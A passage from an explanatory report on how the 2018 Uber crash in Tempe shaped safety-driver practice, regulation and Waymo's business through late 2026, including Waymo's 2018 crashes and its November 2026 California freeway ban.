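The experiment is good evidence about customers but weaker evidence about safety drivers, because Google's testers were employees trying out a convenience feature, while a safety driver is trained and paid to watch. Waymo also had a commercial reason to publicize the experiment when it did. It first showed the videos to reporters on 30 October 2017, about two weeks after it began running cars in Arizona with an empty driver's seat. Those cars still had a Waymo employee in the back to monitor them, according to FreightWaves.

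Most of Waymo's test cars still had safety drivers, and many of those drivers worked alone. Days after the Tempe crash, a reporter contacted all 52 companies with permits to test self-driving cars in California. Among those that replied, only Waymo said it used single drivers, according to Jalopnik's *Almost Everyone Uses Two People For Testing Autonomous Cars Except Uber*. Waymo said it began this in 2015, after a million miles of testing, and only in cars with hardware and software it had validated. New equipment, new drivers and new cities still required two people.

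Waymo's policy was more careful than Uber's, which had put single drivers in cars that needed frequent help. But validated software seldom fails, so Waymo was leaving drivers alone in the cars most likely to make them complacent.

### Two crashes in 2018

In June 2018 a Waymo minivan with a lone safety driver hit the median of a freeway in Mountain View, California. People who said they had seen video from the car told the technology news site The Information that the driver appeared to doze off after about an hour, according to Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Self-Driving Car Crashed After Driver Dozed Off Back In June*. The driver's foot apparently pressed the accelerator, which switched off the automated driving system. The driver did not respond to the alerts that followed, and the van drifted out of its lane. Nobody was hurt. Waymo reported the same sequence to California regulators but did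 not mention sleep.

The crash supports Waymo's view that people make unreliable supervisors, since the software was apparently driving without trouble until a sleeping safety driver switched it off. But Waymo had designed the car so that an accidental touch of the pedal was enough to switch the software off. Like Uber, it had also left one person alone in the car with no system to check whether they were awake. The two companies differed less on supervision than Krafcik's confidence in March had implied.

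Waymo's remedies also resembled Uber's. TaxiPoint's *Waymo's autonomous vehicle crashed after it's human backup driver fell asleep* (2018) reports that Waymo began putting two people in cars on night tests. By November, Waymo had extended this to day shifts and was adding cameras to detect fatigue, according to Engadget's *Waymo reportedly returns safety drivers to its autonomous cars* (2018).

In the second crash, the safety driver was paying attention. On 19 October 2018 a Waymo minivan was travelling at 21 mph in the middle lane of El Camino Real, also in Mountain View, when a car on its left began to merge into its lane, according to Government Technology's *In Waymo Self Driving Car Crash Human Driver Was at Fault*. The safety driver took control and moved right. He had not seen a motorcyclist passing on that side, and the minivan hit and injured the rider.

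Krafcik responded in Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) that the system had been tracking both the merging car and the motorcycle. He wrote that in simulation it slowed down, shifted slightly within its lane and avoided the collision. This is plausible, because the software monitors every direction at once and the driver was looking at the car ahead. But the simulation was Waymo's own, and the post gives no data that would let others check it.

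One such case is also weak evidence on whether safety drivers do more harm than good, because a takeover that causes a crash produces an accident report, while one that prevents a crash usually goes unnoticed. Google had attributed nearly all of its earlier accidents to human drivers, and Elish had already seen a version of the moral crumple zone in those accounts. Many of the accidents were rear-end collisions, and she suggested that the Google cars' unusual caution might have helped to cause them. In his post, Krafcik likewise portrayed the machine as sound and the human as fallible, although he may well have been right in this instance.

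### When removing the driver makes a car safer

That people supervise badly does not by itself justify removing them. A driver who misses half of a car's dangerous failures still catches the other half. The trade-off can be written out, with invented numbers for illustration. Suppose that a car on its own would crash *f* times in a million miles, that the safety driver misses a share *m* of those failures, and that the driver causes *h* crashes that the car would have avoided:

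crashes with a safety driver = *f* × *m* + *h*

crashes without one = *f*

Removing the driver reduces crashes only if *h*, the number of crashes the driver causes, is greater than *f* × (1 − *m*), the number the driver prevents. If the car alone would crash 10 times in a million miles and the driver misses half of its failures, the driver prevents five crashes and would have to cause more than five to make the car less safe. If the car improves to one crash in a million miles, and the driver becomes complacent and misses 80 percent of its failures, the driver prevents one crash in five million miles. A single driver-caused crash like the one in June 2018 would cancel that benefit.

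Waymo's argument becomes stronger as its software improves, but it depends on knowing how often the car would crash on its own. The NTSB similarly said that the danger from a developing system's flaws depends on what other safeguards could keep a failure from causing a crash. It wanted companies to show that they had these safeguards before testing on public roads.

The formula does not account for the possibility that a company will build a less cautious car when it knows a safety driver will be watching, as Uber did when it restricted braking.

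Waymo's conduct in 2018 suggests that it accepted much of this. The Information reported that in about October, Waymo put safety drivers back behind the wheel of its most advanced cars because of safety concerns. For the previous year, they had generally sat in the passenger or back seat.

The company now has much better evidence from its record of driverless miles. In one 2026 edition of Waymo's crash comparison, rear-end collisions account for 57 of 111 crashes with injuries and show one of the smallest improvements on human drivers, 44 percent. This suggests that the pattern Elish noticed persists. The comparison does not show whether the same cars would do even better with an alert person on board.

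### Supervision today

Waymo has continued to expand its driverless operation. In November 2025 California authorised it to drive in a wider range of places and conditions, and in January 2026 Waymo asked the state's Public Utilities Commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan.

Remote workers still assist the cars. When the software meets something unusual, it can send a question to a worker, who sees live video from the car. Waymo says the software stays in control throughout. The arrangement avoids complacency because the worker answers requests instead of watching for hours. But it works only if the software recognises in time that it needs help, which Uber's system failed to do on Mill Avenue.

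Tesla, which competes with Waymo, has relied more on human supervision. Its Autopilot steers and brakes but requires the owner to watch the road, much as the system that Google abandoned did. When Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, it put an employee in the front passenger seat of each car to monitor the driving.

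## What the crash changed for Waymo and the industry

Krafcik told the car dealers in Las Vegas that the crash was "a very sad day" for Waymo because the Uber car had technology "representing the self-driving space", Transport Topics reported. After one self-driving car killed a pedestrian, people might stop trusting all of them. But the crash also took a rival off the road and gave Waymo a chance to look like the careful developer. There is evidence that the crash both hurt and helped Waymo, though some of what followed would probably have happened anyway.

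### Who stopped testing

Uber halted its road tests everywhere on 19 March, the day after the crash. Toyota and the Boston-based developer nuTonomy paused theirs within days. Toyota said it was concerned about the emotional effect on its test drivers, and nuTonomy stopped at the city's request. The chipmaker Nvidia, which supplied Uber, followed about a week later. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he did not know that Nvidia would do anything differently, but that it should take time to see what it could learn.

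Waymo kept driving in Arizona and declined to say whether its plans were changing, according to the Los Angeles Times. On 27 March, nine days after the crash, it announced that it would buy up to 20,000 electric Jaguars for its ride service.

Waymo took a risk, though perhaps a reasonable one, by carrying on before it knew what had caused the crash. It could not rule out that its own cars had the same fault. A pause of a few weeks would have been a small setback, but it would have suggested that Waymo had doubts about cars it was sending out with nobody at the wheel.

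Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, treated the crash as Uber's problem alone. On 26 March he told the state's transportation department to suspend Uber's testing, but he let every other developer continue. The NTSB's findings later supported singling out Uber, but Ducey could not have known them then. He had also courted the industry and signed the orders that let it test freely, which gave him a reason to blame one company rather than the rules.

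### Public trust

The best-known surveys come from the American Automobile Association (AAA), which asks American drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. The share who said yes fell from 78 percent in early 2017 to 63 percent late that year. It rose to 73 percent in April 2018, a few weeks after the crash, and was still 71 percent in early 2019. AAA questioned about 1,000 people each time, so the ten-point rise is very unlikely to be chance.

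The Tempe crash was probably not the only cause. On 23 March 2018, a Tesla driver died in a crash in Mountain View, California, with the car's Autopilot engaged, and that crash was also national news when AAA did its interviews in April. AAA asked about self-driving cars in general, so its survey did not measure whether trust in Waymo fell.

The New York Times counted at least 21 attacks on Waymo's vans around Chandler, where they were based, over about two years, including slashed tyres and thrown rocks. Some residents simply resented being part of an experiment. But in August 2018 a man pointed a revolver at a passing Waymo van and, according to the Arizona Republic, told police that he hated the cars and that Uber had killed someone. His statement is direct evidence that at least one person held Uber's crash against Waymo.

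Waymo's paid service also started cautiously. In March 2018, Krafcik had said that Waymo would open in a second city that year, but the service opened only in the Phoenix suburbs, on 5 December. It was limited to a few hundred people already in Waymo's rider programme, and the cars had safety drivers at the wheel. Waymo did not offer driverless rides to the general public there until October 2020.

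Waymo's own software explains this delay better than the Tempe crash does. That autumn, safety concerns reportedly led Waymo to put safety drivers back behind the wheel. The crash may have made Waymo more afraid of a mistake, but if its cars had been ready, it would have had strong commercial reasons to go ahead.

### How Uber gave up building self-driving cars

The damage to Uber is much easier to trace. Uber closed its Tempe operation in May 2018 and did not resume testing on public roads until 20 December, after an internal assessment and an outside review. It then drove only a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph in Tempe. Testing was still confined to that loop when the NTSB finished its report in November 2019.

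Uber had by then fixed much of what went wrong. It removed action suppression, let the car brake hard even when it could only soften a collision, and raised the limit on jerk from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. The brakes could then build up to Uber's old maximum deceleration, 7 metres per second squared, in a quarter of the time:

7 ÷ 20 = 0.35 seconds

The car on Mill Avenue recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. If it had braked at once, up to that same deceleration, it would have hit Herzberg at about 23 mph instead of 39. This rough calculation is not Uber's, and it leaves out the improved path prediction, which should have made such late braking unnecessary.

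Uber also set up a separate safety department and began building a safety management system, a formal company-wide process for finding and controlling risks. It expected to finish the system in 2024. In December 2020 it sold Uber ATG to Aurora, a rival developer, and invested $400 million in Aurora for a stake of about 26 percent.

The crash weakened Uber ATG, but it does not explain the sale well by itself. In April 2019, a year after Herzberg's death, Toyota and other investors agreed to invest $1 billion in the division at a $7.25 billion valuation. Then the pandemic cut demand for rides, and Uber, under pressure to become profitable, got rid of several expensive projects. ATG was an obvious candidate because it had lost nine months of road testing and then spent at least another 11 months on a one-mile loop. Uber might have sold the division even without the crash, though ATG would probably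 have made more progress for the money spent.

Waymo's standing rose in the meantime. Billington (2018) reported in *Waymo given permit for public testing of fully driverless vehicles in California* that the company could now test there without anyone in the car. It was the first company to get this permission. California had been preparing its driverless rules since before March 2018, so the crash did not create this opportunity. A year later, Waymo was still the only company with such a permit and had not begun the testing it allowed.

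### What the NTSB asked for

Since 2017 NHTSA had invited developers to publish a safety self-assessment, a report on how they handled 12 areas such as crash protection, cybersecurity and object detection. Nobody had to submit one, and NHTSA did not evaluate the reports. By November 2019 it had received 16, although 62 companies held permits to test in California alone. Waymo had published its report in October 2017. Uber published its first in November 2018, more than seven months after the crash.

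The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require these reports from anyone testing on public roads and judge whether each developer had adequate safeguards, including a way to monitor safety drivers. The day after the board adopted its findings, its chairman testified to the Senate that Uber had improved but that the board remained concerned about the safety culture of the many other companies doing similar tests (Sumwalt, 2019, *Highly Automated Vehicles*).

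NHTSA declined in its reply of 6 March 2020, writing that it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate such information for safety (NHTSA, 2020). It called the voluntary approach "the best and quickest way" to achieve transparency and safety, and promised to revisit the question when there was more agreement.

NHTSA had a point about the software, since the NTSB conceded that it is hard to devise a standard test of how well a car perceives its surroundings. But an official could have uncovered much of what went wrong in Tempe without such a test, by asking Uber how many people sat in each car, who checked the cabin video and how often, and which of the Volvo's safety features were switched off.

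Those questions would have had to go beyond a company's own account of itself. Uber's rules on phone use and drug testing would have looked good in a self-assessment, but the company seldom enforced them. A mandatory self-assessment that nobody verified would probably not have prevented Herzberg's death.

### What the states did

Pennsylvania showed that a state could review developers' safety practices. Its transportation department published testing guidance in July 2018, and members of the task force that developed it told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced them. Applicants had to explain how they trained safety drivers and dealt with fatigue and inattention. To test above 25 mph, they needed either a second person in the front of the car or extra training for a driver working alone. Applying was voluntary, but all six developers testing in the state did so, and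 officials asked each for more information before granting a permit.

Arizona did much less. In October 2018 Ducey created an institute to research self-driving technology and advise on policy, but the state had not changed its testing requirements when the NTSB issued its report, so any other company could still test there as Uber had. The board urged Arizona to require developers to submit an application explaining how they would manage crash risk and inattentive drivers, and to have experts review it. In 2021 the legislature instead wrote the main terms of Ducey's March 2018 order into law, so companies using safety drivers still did not have to apply.

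The board found the same gap in other states. As of June 2019, 21 states had no rules on testing self-driving vehicles. The board asked the association of state motor vehicle officials to press those states to adopt a proper application process.

### Congress and the crash reports

A federal law might have settled some of this. The House of Representatives passed a self-driving bill in September 2017, and a Senate committee approved its own version a month later. Both would have made developers submit safety reports, but would also have limited states' power to regulate the cars' design and let companies put many more vehicles on the road that didn't meet existing standards.

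The Senate bill was in trouble before the crash, because several Democrats thought it too weak on safety and wanted to protect people's right to sue. Five days after Herzberg's death, ten senators asked companies testing self-driving cars to drop contract terms that kept customers from suing in court, the Los Angeles Times reported. The crash made a quick compromise harder, and the bill died at the end of 2018. It would have required safety reports from developers, so its failure left them with fewer obligations than the bill's critics had wanted.

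NHTSA did introduce one important requirement in June 2021, when it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and more advanced driver assistance. Tempe probably wasn't the main reason, since three years had passed and crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot had become a bigger concern. The order also differs from the NTSB's proposal because it requires reports after a crash, whereas the board wanted somebody to examine a company's safeguards before its cars went on the road.

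The order has still been useful as the source of Waymo's public crash record. It remained in use in June 2026, when Waymo reported that an SUV had hit one of its stationary cars in Scottsdale, Arizona, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. In January 2025 NHTSA also proposed a programme to review developers' safety practices. This was closer to the board's idea, but it too would have been voluntary.

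### Waymo and Uber as partners

Uber stopped being a rival developer, but it still had millions of riders. In 2023 the two companies agreed to offer Waymo's cars through Uber's app in Phoenix, five years after settling Waymo's lawsuit. They later extended the partnership to Austin and Atlanta, where Uber's app was the only way to book a Waymo.

Waymo's partnership with Uber is now ending. The Phoenix arrangement ended in May 2026, and Waymo moved the cars back into its own fleet there (Popa, 2026, *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix after three years*). In July, Waymo notified Uber that it would launch its own app in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028. Uber's shares fell more than 4 percent on the news (Popa, 2026, *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta*). The current contract is expected to run until May 2028 (Huang, 2026, *Waymo weighs ending Uber robotaxi role as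 app control battle intensifies*).

Uber had complained about the safety and reliability of Waymo's cars. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called booking through Uber a "crapshoot", according to Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026), since a customer cannot be sure of getting a Waymo. Both companies are negotiating in public, which is a reason to treat both complaints with caution. The crash helped push Uber out of building self-driving cars, but the end of exclusivity frees it to offer other developers' cars in those cities, which would help Waymo's competitors find passengers.

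### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to state data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. El Español reported in *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) that the company adds about 50 million driverless miles every quarter across all its cities. That quarterly figure is ten times the total mileage Krafcik cited in Las Vegas.

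These numbers are the best reason to doubt that Tempe did lasting harm to Waymo's business, since people would not have taken 1.5 million rides in a month if they were too frightened to get in. But in AAA's survey after the crash, 63 percent of American adults said they would feel less safe walking or cycling near a self-driving car. Ride counts cannot show whether that has changed, because pedestrians and cyclists do not choose which cars they meet.

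Waymo also faces little direct competition in California. A California Assembly paper describes it as the only company with a permit to deploy self-driving cars there rather than just test them. Uber's departure is only part of the reason. Cruise, owned by General Motors, became a much closer rival, but it lost its driverless permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work the following year.

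Investors have valued Waymo at $126 billion, but the Alphabet division that contains it lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). The division includes other businesses, so not all of the loss is Waymo's. Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, which adds to the company's costs and to traffic.

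Waymo's most serious current problem is on freeways. It paused freeway rides in May 2026 and filed a recall report in June that described more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed work zones. It resumed the rides later in the year. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that on 5 November three of its cars drove into a closed section of Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

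California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the incidents were largely isolated and that nobody was hurt on Route 101. This defence is weak because the department had complained that the same failure kept recurring after Waymo tried to fix it.

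By 17 November, when the order became public, Waymo had stopped freeway rides across the country. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, including Phoenix. Potter puts the number of areas at 15. California's order had no force in Arizona, so Waymo itself chose to stop the rides in Phoenix. It had kept driving after Uber's crash in March 2018, but this time the fault was in its own cars and a regulator had already acted.

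Phoenix police are also investigating a crash on 16 November that involved two Waymo cars and left one person with life-threatening injuries. Both cars were stopped at an intersection when an oncoming vehicle hit one of them at high speed and pushed it into the other, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis*. Nothing reported so far suggests that Waymo's software was at fault.

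Waymo still carries passengers on ordinary streets, and it is testing on freeways with trained staff at the wheel. To resume driverless freeway rides in California, it must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The department has not said how long its review will take.
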